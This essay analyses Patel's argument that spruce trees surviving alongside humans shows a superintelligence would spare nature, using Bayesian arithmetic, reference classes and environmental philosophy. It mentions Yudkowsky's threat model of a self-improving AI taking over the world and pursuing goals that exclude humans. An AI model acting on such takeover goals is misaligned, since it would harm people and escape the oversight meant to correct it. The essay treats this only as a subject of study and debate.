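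Affection for an animal and its beauty can help save it, especially when a single practice is doing the damage and a government can ban it. Rulers rescued the Arabian oryx partly because, according to Gulf News' *Once extinct in the wild, the Arabian oryx is no longer classified*, it has deep ties to the region's heritage and cultural identity. Banning hunting was a small sacrifice for them, whereas saving hedgehogs would require people to change how they farm and where they drive. Being liked can even endanger a species. A video of its squeak made the desert rain frog of Namibia and South Africa famous, and ABC Color reports that demand for it as a pet has risen since then, while diamond mines and energy projects spread over its habitat.

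People rarely hesitate to wipe out an organism that seriously harms them or their livestock if they can. Most pests and germs have survived because people usually can't. Eradication was possible for smallpox, which had no other host, and for rinderpest, which had a good vaccine. It is harder for malaria mosquitoes, which breed in countless puddles across a continent, and for screwworms, which can fly back over a border when a programme weakens. The reservations about full extinction in the *Science* paper are recent, and almost nobody has yet had to give up anything for them.

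Most species belong in none of these groups, because no one ever made a decision about them. Some have disappeared without anyone deciding they should. The rest survive because they live where people have had no reason to clear the land, or where clearing it would cost too much. Snails at ocean vents benefited from being ignored in this way until mining companies took an interest in the minerals around them.

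Spruces were lucky in nearly every way. People can sell their wood, like how they look, and have brought them indoors at Christmas for centuries. They do people hardly any harm. Above all, most spruces grow in northern forests that are too cold for most crops, so few farmers wanted the land. If Norway spruce had needed warm, flat, well-watered soil, it would have had to compete with wheat for land.

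## How much can one case of general intelligence tell us about others?

Patel used spruce trees to infer something about humans, and then used humans to infer something about other general intelligences. If most spruces survived because few farmers wanted their land, the first inference is weaker. A little arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much each step can tell us.

### From spruce trees to human nature

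A simple model divides general intelligences into keepers, which leave most of nature standing however powerful they become, and removers, which replace it with something they like better as soon as they can. Someone who doesn't know which kind humans are might give each an even chance, then observe that spruces are still standing.

Her conclusion should depend on how likely she was to see the trees in either case. If humans are keepers, the trees would almost certainly still be there, with a probability of, say, 0.99. If humans are removers, the trees would probably still be there too, with a probability of, say, 0.95, because nobody yet knows how to turn the northern forests into something people would like better. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, she multiplies her odds by the ratio of these two numbers, which is about 1.04. This raises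 the probability that humans are keepers from 50 per cent to 51 per cent.

Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, and an observation with a ratio of exactly 1 is no evidence. When Yudkowsky told Patel that the present was not evidence "one way or the other", he was in effect saying that the ratio was very close to 1.

Patel could dispute the 0.95. People already have chainsaws, bulldozers and herbicides, and a species of removers might have cleared far more of the north by now. If he thought such a species would have left the spruces standing only half the time, the same view from the window would raise her estimate from 50 per cent to 66. But a high figure is easier to defend, because removers with the technology of 2023 would still have needed timber and would have had to pay for every hectare they cleared.

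Better evidence would come from cases in which people could get rid of something and stood to gain by it. Suppose keepers would spare a valuable forest on good soil 60 per cent of the time and removers only 10 per cent. If the two were equally likely at first, one such forest left standing would raise the probability that people are keepers to 86 per cent, and one cleared forest would lower it to 31 per cent. History contains both kinds of case. Governments protected sei whales while whalers could still catch them, though few were left by then. The Polynesian settlers of New Zealand hunted the moa to extinction. The eradication of smallpox doesn't help us tell keepers from removers, because both would have wanted it gone.

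The most informative case would be a people who could replace a forest with something they liked better, without effort or expense, but left it alone. Nobody has been in that position. The closest case is a rich landowner who could afford to replace a wood with almost anything. Many such landowners keep the wood, which is better evidence for Patel's view than the whole Siberian forest. However, they are few, and they can get their food and timber from someone else's land.

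### From humans to another mind

If humans did turn out to be keepers, that would be one success in one trial. In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace showed that if every success rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start, then after *s* successes in *n* trials the chance that the next trial succeeds is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Here, that chance is 2/3.

Two-thirds would be a good result for Patel, but much of it comes from the starting point, since Laplace's rule gives 1/2 before any trial. Yudkowsky attacked this kind of starting point late in the interview. He said that giving AI a 50 per cent chance of turning out well, because the outcome will be either good or bad, is like giving yourself a 50 per cent chance of winning the lottery because you will either win or lose. He thinks people should spread their uncertainty over all the things an AI might try to bring about, most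 of which don't include humans.

Patel had already made the fair objection that, given what people know about how developers train AI, nobody should treat every arrangement of the solar system as equally likely. Treating possibilities as equally likely requires first deciding what counts as one possibility, and dividing them into "kept" and "not kept" is no more neutral than dividing them by every goal a mind could have.

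A sceptic might therefore start at 10 per cent, but that figure alone doesn't determine how much one success should move her. Statisticians often describe belief about an unknown success rate with a beta distribution, which has parameters *a* and *b*. The expected rate is *a*/(*a* + *b*), and after one success it becomes (*a* + 1)/(*a* + *b* + 1).

| Prior belief | What it assumes about general intelligences | Chance of a keeper before any case | Chance that the next is a keeper, after one keeper |
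|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), Laplace's rule | Any share of them could be keepers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Beta(1, 9) | They are a mixed group in which keepers are probably a small minority | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.9) | Either nearly all are keepers or hardly any are | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The last two rows start from the same 10 per cent but end far apart because the priors differ in how much one case reveals about others. Someone who tastes one berry from an unfamiliar bush learns a good deal about the other berries on it, but tasting one from a basket of mixed wild fruit reveals very little about the rest. Beta(0.1, 0.9) represents the assumption that general intelligences are alike, as berries on one bush are, and Beta(1, 9) represents the assumption that they vary like the fruit in the basket.

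The difference depends on the correlation between one mind and the next, which equals 1/(*a* + *b* + 1). The estimate moves that fraction of the way from its old value to 1. With Beta(1, 9), the correlation is 1/11, so the estimate moves one-eleventh of the way from 0.10 to 1. With Beta(0.1, 0.9), the correlation is 1/2, so it moves half of the way. This correlation is the numerical form of premise 5 in Patel's argument, that a superintelligence would be enough like humans.

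We can't learn the correlation from observing humans alone. Under both of the sceptic's priors, the first case had a 10 per cent chance of being a keeper, so finding that it is one doesn't favour either prior. A second case would begin to distinguish them, because the chance that it is also a keeper is 18 per cent under one prior and 55 per cent under the other. Until there is a second case, anyone using the argument needs some other basis for judging how alike general intelligences are.

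All of this also assumed we knew that humans are keepers, but the spruces are only weak evidence of that. Someone who starts out 10 per cent sure that humans are keepers and uses the earlier figures of 0.99 and 0.95 ends up only 10.4 per cent sure. Her probability that the next mind is a keeper then rises from 10 per cent to 10.2 per cent with a Beta(0.1, 0.9) prior, and by even less with Beta(1, 9).

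Astronomers face the same difficulty with the origin of life. Life appeared fairly soon after the Earth became habitable, which many people take as a sign that it starts easily wherever it can. In *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, David Spiegel and Edwin Turner (2012) modelled life as beginning at random at a constant average rate, and tried different prior beliefs about that rate. The early start favoured higher rates, but the resulting estimate depended mostly on the prior, and the evidence remained compatible with life being extremely rare. They concluded that finding one independent origin of life, on Mars for example, would be much stronger evidence.

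### Who is there to look

Spiegel and Turner also had to allow for a selection effect. Intelligent observers took billions of years to evolve on Earth. If that is typical, anyone who asks when life began must live on a planet where it began early enough for observers to evolve, so an early start is partly a precondition for asking the question.

Patel's argument has a version of the same problem. People need other living things for food and oxygen. Suppose general intelligence arose on 100 planets, and on 90 of them it ruined the biosphere and then starved. The survivors on the other ten would see healthy forests and feel reassured. But the inhabitants of the 90 would also have seen healthy forests for as long as they were able to discuss the question, so nobody could tell from the forests which group they were in.

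This effect applies only to things observers cannot live without. Humans would still be here if spruces had died out, as they are still here without moa. They could therefore have observed a world without spruces, so Patel's argument is stronger for using one kind of tree than it would have been using the biosphere as a whole.

But Patel picked spruces knowing that they had survived. Anyone choosing that way would name a survivor whether humans tend to keep other species or remove them, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Listing the species in advance would be a fairer test, but the result would still depend on who draws up the list. Fewer than one in a hundred species on the Red List have died out, whereas Australia lost most of its large animals after people arrived.

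Forecasters call such a list a reference class, the set of cases they treat as comparable to the one they want to predict. People who worry about AI might choose large animals, which competed with humans for space and food, while more hopeful people might choose trees. Humans don't resemble either very closely from a superintelligence's standpoint, and the record doesn't settle which list to use.

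*Homo sapiens* has also existed for only 300,000 years, which *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* argues is far too short a time to judge whether general intelligence helps a species to last. Horseshoe crabs have been around about 1,500 times as long. According to the paper, another 100 million years of human survival would only begin to count as meaningful evidence, while extinction in the next few thousand years would be a clear negative result.

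The record is an even poorer guide to how an intelligent species treats others. By the paper's dates, people took roughly 290,000 of those 300,000 years to develop farming. Before then, hunters with fire could change a forest and kill its largest animals, but they could not have replaced it across a continent. So for almost all of the hundreds of thousands of years of general intelligence that Patel spoke of, the spruces' survival did not depend on human restraint.

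### Are there any other cases?

The biologist Ernst Mayr raised the same difficulty in 1995, when he and the astronomer Carl Sagan debated whether intelligent life exists elsewhere. Heinberg (2025), in *Are We Too Smart for Our Own Good?*, quotes Mayr's point that eyes have evolved independently scores of times, but high intelligence only once. Biologists can therefore learn what eyes are generally like by comparing many separately evolved eyes, but they cannot make such a comparison for minds like ours.

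Yudkowsky agreed that this was a severe handicap. He told Patel that knowing even two alien species would vastly expand people's idea of what is possible. He imagined an alien who had watched 10,000 planets go through what Earth is going through and could say how it usually ends.

Even so, he made a few guesses about aliens from the human case. It would not surprise him if they took strong pleasure in mating, or had a treat they enjoyed more than more nutritious food. He thought they might play Go, perhaps on a board of another size, but would not play chess, because chess has too many particular pieces. He was most willing to generalize from humans when a feature had a cause that would also operate elsewhere, and he did not expect aliens to share the accidents of human history. Nobody can tell from humans alone whether a fondness for forests has such a cause or is one of those accidents.

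Some close relatives of modern humans might count as extra cases. Neanderthals had large brains, made tools and used fire, and they lived in Europe for hundreds of thousands of years without wiping out its large animals. But they were few, and they never had machines or farms. They also shared an ancestor with us well under a million years ago, so any traits we have in common may come from that ancestry rather than from general intelligence.

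Neanderthals are more interesting as the victims, because a species that could think, plan and make tools is a closer match for humans than a conifer. Patel wanted to know what happens to a weaker species when a general intelligence appears. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that humans had wiped out the other human species or interbred with them a little. He thought it significant that their DNA makes up about 3 per cent of our genome and not 97.

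Neanderthals were much less numerous to begin with, so the small share does not measure violence. Climate, disease and competition for food may each have contributed to their disappearance about 40,000 years ago. But if Patel had started with Neanderthals, he would have struggled to reach a hopeful conclusion.

Great apes have a weaker claim than humans to general intelligence, but chimpanzees show how one clever primate behaves without human culture. *Primate population dynamics over 32.9 years at Ngogo, Kibale National Park, Uganda* (Lwanga and colleagues, 2011) reports that red colobus monkeys declined steeply at a site with an unusually large chimpanzee community, and that hunting by the chimpanzees was the likeliest main cause. This evidence comes from only one forest, but it gives no sign that restraint comes naturally to primates.

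Human societies offer the most cases. People in the Americas and Australia had almost no contact with those in Europe and Asia for more than 10,000 years, and they developed their own ways of farming, hunting and burning. But as Francis Galton pointed out in 1889, societies often share a custom because they inherited or borrowed it, so counting each as a separate case exaggerates the evidence.

Counting each human society as a separate case exaggerates the evidence, because the societies are correlated. If any two cases have a correlation of *r*, then *n* of them provide as much evidence as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred societies provide about as much evidence as two independent cases, and adding more societies can never bring the total above two. The correlation may be higher than 0.5 for basic human motives, since all humans have nearly the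 same brain.

The differences between societies are more useful for this question than the number of societies. *The Green Archipelago* (Totman 1989) describes how builders of castles and cities had stripped much of Japan's accessible old forest by the late seventeenth century. Rulers and villages then restricted felling, and later generations planted trees on a large scale. In New Zealand, the moa died out before any such restraint could save them. If peoples with the same kind of mind differ this much according to their circumstances and customs, then general intelligence cannot by itself determine what happens to a forest, and a mind with a different origin could differ much more.

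### The argument from persistence

Besides citing the history of humans and trees, Patel held that a forecaster should expect things to stay as they are "unless you have very good reasons to think otherwise", and that a prediction of enormous change needs ironclad reasons.

Early in the 2023 interview, Yudkowsky had mocked this rule. He said that by Patel's reasoning they should expect calendars never to show 2024, since no year had ever been 2024. Patel replied that people have strong reasons to expect the new year, and that human preferences are harder to predict than dates. Yudkowsky asked whether people would stop wanting food, children and status when the new year came. Patel said he meant only that people's preferences might not carry over to a situation nobody had been in before.

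By this point both men assumed that something would stay the same. Patel expected people's visible behaviour to continue, while Yudkowsky expected their underlying wants to continue and produce new behaviour when new options arrived. A rule that things persist doesn't determine which things persist. If people's wants stay constant while their powers grow, the forests may change, and keeping the forests constant might require those wants to change.

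When the argument came up again near the end, Yudkowsky said that everything Patel thought of as normal had lasted only a brief moment in the universe's 13.8 billion years, and that a great deal had changed in the last 20,000 years alone. Patel thought the same reasoning could support a belief in the rapture, when believers rise to heaven. A theologian could point to the same upheavals and ask whether the rapture would really be any stranger, and Patel thought it would be much stranger. Yudkowsky answered that the rapture breaks the laws of physics and his own forecast does not. Patel's complaint still had some force, because physics permits many things that will never happen.

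Yudkowsky then turned to the history of life. For billions of years, he said, the universe contained only things that formed by accident and lasted a while. Then something appeared that could copy itself, and eventually living things covered the Earth. He asked Patel whether, in the long run, intelligent beings that design other intelligent beings would replace a world of things that copy themselves. Patel accepted that they would. Yudkowsky replied that Patel therefore already believed in a change that would overturn everything he called normal, "down to the leaves and the trees around you", even though Patel's own scepticism would rule it out. Patel called this a really good point but said it left open how and when the change would happen.

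Yudkowsky's answer shows that something's having lasted until now doesn't rule out its disappearance, but it doesn't show that the trees would disappear. Patel can still use a milder form of the rule, starting from the present and asking for better reasons the larger and sooner the predicted change is. But even the milder form is weaker here, because the question supposes that somebody has built a superintelligence, so the world has already changed in the respect that matters most.

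The physicist J. Richard Gott gave the rule a mathematical form in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). If you come across something at a random moment in its existence, after it has lasted a time *t*, the chance that it lasts at least a further time *T* is *t*/(*t* + *T*). Patel predicted that spruces would be around for millions of years. If we take this as three million years and count from the start of *Homo sapiens*, Gott's formula gives spruces and humans about a 9 per cent chance of continuing to coexist for that long.

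Other starting points give very different answers. The oldest known spruce fossil is about 136 million years old, which would make another three million years 98 per cent likely. If we count only the time spruces have survived alongside industrial machinery, about 250 years, the chance is less than one in 10,000. Choosing a starting point is another way of choosing a reference class, and there is no starting point yet for spruces living alongside a superintelligence.

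### Historical pattern or causal mechanism?

These exchanges reflected a disagreement about method that Yudkowsky had been having for years. In November 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog about whether an AI might improve itself so quickly that it took over the world (*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013).

Hanson saw a long history of steady growth interrupted by a few sudden jumps to a faster rate, which came with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He used the spacing and size of these jumps to estimate when the next one might come, and he expected the economy's doubling time to fall to between a week and a month after it.

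Yudkowsky replied that the right method depends on the problem. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket before launch because they know precisely how each part behaves. For familiar kinds of work, such as a building project, people make better estimates by asking how long similar projects took than by trusting their own plans. He called this use of past cases the outside view. But he thought it failed for things that are really new, because people end up arguing about which past cases are similar. For those, he thought people could at best picture the causes at work and draw rough conclusions where the reasons overwhelmingly favored one answer.

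His example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a computer chip. The trend had lasted for decades, but human engineers had produced it, thinking at human speed. If minds a million times faster took over the work, he saw no reason for the trend to continue at the same pace, because its cause would have changed.

Hanson did not accept that his method was superficial. A hammer's weight, for example, matters to someone who has to carry it, and its colour matters to someone who wants to hang it on a wall as decoration, but neither property is deep or shallow in itself. He thought his ideas from the study of economic growth were the relevant ones here, and thousands of researchers had tested them over decades, while Yudkowsky had largely worked out his own.

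Yudkowsky answered with the example of Socrates drinking hemlock. One person predicts that Socrates will die because hemlock has killed other people. Another predicts it from knowing what the poison does to the junctions between nerves and muscles, and could do so without ever having seen such a death. Both are right about Socrates, but only the second would know what to expect if the drinker's nerves worked differently.

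Patel's use of the spruces resembles Hanson's method but rests on much less evidence. Hanson had several transitions and a body of economic theory to work from, and still saw a 25% to 50% chance that his series would not continue roughly as before. Someone who shares his respect for historical patterns should be at least that unsure about a pattern with only one case.

The causal method does not have an impressive record either. Yudkowsky could not think of a historical contest in which careful reasoning about causes had beaten extending a trend, though he allowed that he might not know enough history. He and Hanson mainly discussed two routes to machine intelligence, programs written by hand and detailed copies of human brains. Neither causal reasoning nor extending trends led them to expect the systems that developers went on to build, which learn from huge amounts of data.

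### If the present is no evidence, what is?

Patel pressed Yudkowsky on a difficulty with his position. He asked how anyone should reason about what general intelligence does if a world that has contained it for hundreds of thousands of years is no evidence. Yudkowsky told him to look at what has changed, ask why it changed, and study the processes behind people's choices.

Two people can study the same process and disagree about where it leads. Patel and Yudkowsky had already disagreed about whether most parents would accept a healthier substitute for their children's DNA. They considered settling it with a Twitter poll, but agreed that their followers were unusual. Yudkowsky added that respondents would not yet have the enhanced intelligence the question was about. When only a future population could test an explanation, the person offering it has a lot of room to follow their own taste.

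Patel also complained that Yudkowsky's theory made one spectacular prediction and hardly any smaller ones. He compared Yudkowsky to an economist who predicts that a depression will destroy civilisation within ten years but can't name anything that should happen first. Yudkowsky replied that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the route. A person can be confident that a champion Go program will beat her without knowing any of its moves. He also pointed out that Darwin's theory was true even though it made few of the striking advance predictions that Newton's did. Patel thought Darwin's theory was far better developed than our current knowledge of intelligence, which he compared to the hints of natural selection in the Roman poet Lucretius.

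Patel has the stronger argument on this point. Darwin could support his theory with evidence from pigeons, barnacles and the finches of the Galápagos, and the evidence from each might have turned out differently. People are confident in a Go program because they have watched it win many games, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

Yudkowsky relied on the single human case too. He argued that minds end up wanting strange things, and his evidence was that evolution shaped humans to have offspring and they invented contraception and ice cream. Patel said that if humans were the evidence, there was reason for hope, because most of them still have children. Yudkowsky could reply that he was using humans to study a mechanism, and that he could check it against many separate appetites within one species. But those appetites all come from the same lineage and the same brain, so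 they support his argument less than the same number of independent cases would.

Even if the mere survival of spruces is almost worthless as evidence, the present still offers evidence about why they survived. Researchers can test each reason people have had for keeping spruces by looking at what people do when that reason is absent. Each reason also allows a prediction about a mind in other circumstances, which the trees' survival alone does not.

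A much more capable species could make better materials than timber, grow food anywhere and clear land with almost no effort. It would then have no practical reason to keep the trees and could easily replace them, so their future would depend on whether it still liked having them.

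## Would more capable humans keep nature as it is?

Patel's forecast that spruce trees will exist millions of years from now assumes that much smarter people would still want them. Yudkowsky expected people with far more options to end up with something stranger than a spruce forest. He based this on a general theory of what happens when people with old desires get new options, and most of his examples were about food, sex and children.

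### The options argument

The theory begins with natural selection. Fifty thousand years ago, people had few options for what to eat, make and do, and among those options, the things they most wanted mostly helped them leave descendants. A taste for sugar and fat led them to ripe fruit and marrow, which gave them calories they needed. A desire for sex led to children. People did not need a separate wish to spread their genes, because these simpler wishes had the same effect.

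Humans then began to build up culture, which can change within a lifetime, while genes take many generations. They invented new options, and Yudkowsky stressed that they looked for ones that would give them more of what they already wanted. Ice cream, for example, combines more sugar and fat than any food on the savannah did, so it satisfies people's cravings better than the foods they evolved to crave, but it is worse for them.

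Yudkowsky connected this with Goodhart's law. In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that a statistic tends to become unreliable once a government uses it to guide policy. Yudkowsky gave the example of a carpentry test whose high scorers are good carpenters, as long as the people taking it have never been to school. If somebody then pays for high scores, people will study for the test, and some of them will score higher than the good carpenters but build worse tables. In the same way, sweetness was a good test of food until people started making things purely to be sweet.

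People use contraception to have sex without having children. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* found that in more than half of all countries women were having too few children to replace the population. When Patel pointed out that most people still have children, Yudkowsky answered that nobody has yet offered parents everything they like about having children without the DNA. He imagined replacing the DNA with a tougher material that carried rewritten information and would also make the child a bit smarter. Patel said he would take the offer for his own children, though he thought most people would refuse.

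Yudkowsky gave the spruces' survival little weight because he thought people choose things further from the ancestral world as their options grow.

His examples support a weaker conclusion. People with a freezer full of ice cream still eat fruit, and many limit how much ice cream they eat because they also want to be healthy. Yudkowsky said that ice cream would have been very hard to predict from knowing what evolution selected for. So the theory is a reason to expect change, but it can't be used to predict what will change. Whether that change threatens spruces depends on what people want from them.

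### Liking forests and wanting this forest

Factories can satisfy people who want a green decoration with lights in December, and most American households that put up a Christmas tree now use an artificial one.

Manufactured substitutes for a view of nature have worked less well. Peter Kahn and colleagues (2008), in *A plasma display window?*, gave 90 people mildly stressful tasks in an office. A third of them sat by a window overlooking trees and a fountain, a third had a large screen showing the same scene live, and a third faced a blank wall. Heart rates came down faster at the window than at the wall, but the screen did no better than the wall. The experiment was small and tested only one kind of screen, and people who could build any screen they liked would presumably fix its faults.

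But people can also want one particular thing. Parents who love their daughter do not want to exchange her for a more lovable girl, however many they could choose from, because no other girl would be her. If people feel that way about forests, they would not want to replace them with something more appealing, so the comparison with ice cream does not apply.

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended a bias towards keeping valuable things even when people could replace them with something more valuable. He thought, for example, that people would have some reason not to knock down All Souls, the Oxford college where he had taught, even if they could put up a better college in its place. A person can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to her. He also thought, more tentatively, that people should accept some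 things as given and not try to shape everything.

Cohen did not mean this bias to be absolute, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains the paper. That matters when there are many alternatives. Suppose people score every possible landscape by how much they like it, the scores follow a bell curve, and spruce forest scores higher than 99.9 per cent of the landscapes designers might come up with. The designers then produce alternatives at random. The table gives the chance that the forest is still the favourite, first on its score alone and then with a bonus of two standard deviations because it already exists.

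| Number of alternatives | No bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | under 0.01% | 99.8% |
| 10 million | practically 0% | 17% |

With a bonus that large, the forest would beat ten thousand rivals but probably not ten million. Real designers would also aim at what people like, so they would find something people prefer to the forest sooner than they would by chance. Only people who refuse every substitute would be sure to keep the forest.

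Philosophers disagree about what could justify refusing to replace something valuable with something better. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three explanations, finds problems with two and prefers the third, which he calls object-affecting conservatism. On that view, the reason not to replace a forest is what would happen to that forest, and a better replacement would do nothing for it.

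But even people who want the tree itself may change it. Out of love for the American chestnut, people have spent decades crossing it with the Chinese chestnut, and scientists in New York State gave it a wheat gene for an enzyme that breaks down the acid the blight fungus uses to kill bark. Yudkowsky's giant sparkling spruces could arrive through a long series of such improvements, each small enough that people still call the result a spruce.

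People biased towards what exists will also favour whatever exists in their own time. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of his colleagues took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, and so underestimated the long decline. He called this shifting baseline syndrome. Children who grow up among redesigned trees may want to keep those trees, for much the same reasons that Cohen wanted to keep All Souls.

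### Nature's value apart from people

Many arguments for protecting nature appeal to human interests. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* mentions health, living standards, potential medicines and the loss of wilderness as a source of awe. Most of these reasons would weaken as people became more capable. People who could design any molecule would not need to search forests for medicines, but they might still visit forests to feel awe.

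Aldo Leopold, an American forester, gave reasons for preserving nature that depend less on what people need. In *A Sand County Almanac* (1949), he recalled firing into a wolf pack as a young man, when he believed that fewer wolves would mean more deer, and watching the old wolf die. He later saw mountains where the wolves were gone and the deer had eaten every bush and then starved. He proposed a "land ethic" that counted soils, waters, plants and animals as members of the moral community. He wrote that an act is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community".

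In *Is there a need for a new, an environmental ethic* (1973), Richard Routley drew on Leopold and added a thought experiment in which the last man on Earth kills every animal and plant he can reach, perhaps painlessly. The Western ethics Routley was criticising allows people to do as they wish so long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man has no other people to harm, so he does nothing wrong by that standard, but Routley thought he was plainly doing wrong. Routley called the traditional view "human chauvinism" and, as *The Early Development of Environmental Ethics* (2010) explains, regarded it as one more prejudice in favour of a privileged class.

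In *The Last Man*, Lamb examines the logic of the example, including what it fails to show. One limit is that the last man gains nothing by destroying everything, so people can condemn him and still think it fine to replace a forest with something they would enjoy more.

A less famous version in the same paper comes closer to the question about spruces. In it, radiation has made a whole generation sterile, and they know nobody will come after them. They humanely kill the wild animals, plough up the good land and turn the remaining forests into quarries and plantations. Their reasons are ordinary, such as meeting their needs or keeping themselves busy. Routley thought these people were behaving badly too, but fewer readers are likely to feel sure of it, because these people benefit from what they do.

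### The case for changing nature

Some people who care deeply about animals do not want nature to stay as it is. In *Reprogramming Predators* (2009), the philosopher David Pearce proposed that people let meat-eating species die out or alter their genes so that they no longer hunt, and then control the numbers of their prey with contraceptives. Jeff McMahan was more cautious in *The Meat Eaters* (2010). He argued that suffering is bad for an antelope whether a lion or a human causes it, and that people would have a reason to gradually replace carnivores with new plant-eating species if they could do so without an ecological upheaval that did even more harm. He thought that trying this with present knowledge could easily cause a disaster.

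Oscar Horta's *Debunking the Idyllic View of Natural Processes* (2010) starts from how animals reproduce. A female cod can lay millions of eggs in a season. If the number of cod stays steady, an average of only two offspring from each pair live to breed, and nearly all the others starve or are eaten very young. Horta concluded that if such young animals can feel, suffering in the wild far exceeds happiness. He also criticised the return of wolves to Yellowstone, which Leopold would have welcomed. Supporters hoped that frightened elk would do less damage to young trees.

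J. Baird Callicott defended Leopold's side in *Animal Liberation: A Triangular Affair* (1980). He argued that pain is information an animal needs, and that ridding nature of pain would make no sense to anyone who values the ecosystem as a whole. In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka proposed treating wild animals as sovereign communities with a right to run their own lives, much as one country should treat another. Horta replied that a country where almost every child died soon after birth would be a failed state, and other countries would have good reason to intervene.

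Researchers also disagree about whether nature is as miserable as Horta thinks. In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a mathematical argument that suffering must outweigh enjoyment among wild animals. In *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (2019), Zach Groff and Ng found a mistake in the proof. Once they corrected it, evolutionary reasoning alone could not establish which was greater. In *Positive Wild Animal Welfare* (2023), Heather Browning and Walter Veit argue that many young animals may die before they can feel anything, and that the survivors may get a good deal of pleasure from eating, playing and exploring.

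More capable humans could settle some of this by finding out which animals feel what. They might also learn enough to intervene safely, which would remove McMahan's main reason for waiting. Greater knowledge would then make interference more likely among the people who care most about animal suffering. None of these philosophers objects to spruces. A world on Pearce's plan could have plenty of them, but lynxes would not hunt in the forest and someone would control how many hares were born there.

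### Respect for what nobody made

In his essay *On green* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to describe what such plans leave out. The title comes from the card game Magic: The Gathering, in which each colour has its own outlook. He associates green with nature, tradition and letting things be. He wrote that people with other outlooks tend to translate green into their own terms, as a warning that people don't know enough to interfere, a claim that nature has rights, or advice to accept what people are too weak to change.

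People who enhanced themselves would be less ignorant and less weak, but Carlsmith thinks green would still have something to add, perhaps more than before. He imagines someone casually cutting down a giant, ancient redwood for lumber and feels that this would be wrong. He settles on the word "respect" to explain why, though he admits he cannot define it and says it might not survive careful reflection. He isn't thinking of vaccines the forest might contain or the pleasure other people take in the tree. He doesn't believe the tree is conscious, and calling its claim a "right" seems strained to him. It worries him that he feels more respect for trees that are large, old and impressive.

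Carlsmith's other example is the northern white rhino. The last male died in Kenya in March 2018, leaving two females who cannot bear young. People wept over him, but not over all the species that might have existed and never did. Carlsmith compares their feeling to love for a particular dog or daughter, which starts from what already exists.

Carlsmith's views give little support to the idea that people will leave nature alone. He points out that whatever people do is also part of nature, so they cannot decide whether to fell the tree or guard it by appealing to nature. Protecting the rhino takes a great deal of interference. His best guess is that much of the value of a good future lies in more radical change, although he hopes people will begin from what they love now.

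Readers who replied to *On green* differed in whether they felt any of this. One would not wantonly cut down a rare big tree, but only because he avoids irreversible decisions about rare objects. Another thought Carlsmith had described the attitude well, but disliked it. He suspected that he was genetically unable to respond to oxytocin, a hormone associated with affection, and that other people's love of nature was a side effect of the hormone. His biological explanation is a guess, but if the feeling does depend on something in the brain, people who can redesign their brains could strengthen or remove it, and those who lack it now might see no reason to add it.

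Writers who start from the idea of human power also disagree, and people with their different views could do very different things with a forest even if they had the same technology. Roger King reports that the philosopher Eric Katz thinks human intervention leaves only marks of domination on nature. Others regard the traces people leave on a landscape as part of belonging to it. Brennan (2007) argues in *Dominating Nature* that people should try to be worthy of nature's respect, even though nature cannot respect anyone. Roots of Progress' *The surrender of the gods part 2* dismisses calls to limit growth as surrender in a battle with nature, and says that living in harmony with nature first requires giving up a romantic picture of it.

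### Do cleverer people care more about nature?

Patel's prediction would be more likely to be right if concern for nature grew with intelligence. There is little evidence that it does, but some of that evidence comes from good data.

*IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (Catharine Gale and colleagues, 2007) used data on 8,170 people from a large British study that had followed them from birth. They took intelligence tests at age ten, in 1980, and reported their diets at 30, when about 4.5 per cent said they were vegetarian. Each extra 15 points of childhood IQ (one standard deviation) was associated with 1.38 times the odds of being vegetarian, or 1.20 times after adjusting for sex, education and social class. A third of the self-described vegetarians ate fish or chicken, and people give up meat for their health as well as for animals.

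*Childhood intelligence predicts voter turnout, voting preferences, and political involvement in adulthood* (Deary, Batty and Gale, 2008) used the same study. People who had voted Green in 2001 had an average childhood IQ of about 108, compared with 103 or 104 for Labour and Conservative voters. Liberal Democrat voters also averaged about 108, so the difference may have had more to do with liberal politics in general than with nature.

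In *Green Returns to Education*, Tanyaporn Chankrajang and Raya Muttarak (2017) tried to separate the effect of schooling from the traits of people who stay in school. They used differences in the number of teachers per child across regions of Thailand and over time, which individual pupils did not control. Extra schooling made people more likely to take environmentally friendly actions that required some knowledge, but it had no significant effect on their concern about global warming or their willingness to pay an environmental tax.

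Dan Kahan and colleagues studied 1,540 American adults in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012). People who knew more science were very slightly less worried about climate change (a correlation of –0.05), as were people who were better with numbers (–0.09). But higher scores went with more worry among people with egalitarian values, and with less worry among people who favoured hierarchy and individualism. The two groups were further apart among high scorers, so ability may have helped people argue for what their own side already believed.

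Small uncertainties in these results become large when the results are extended to a mind far outside the human range. In the most favourable result, the one on vegetarians, the odds ratio of 1.38 would give a mind with an IQ of 250 about a 54 per cent chance of being vegetarian. The adjusted ratio of 1.20 would give about 23 per cent, and its margin of error, from 1.06 to 1.36, would give anything from 8 to 51 per cent.

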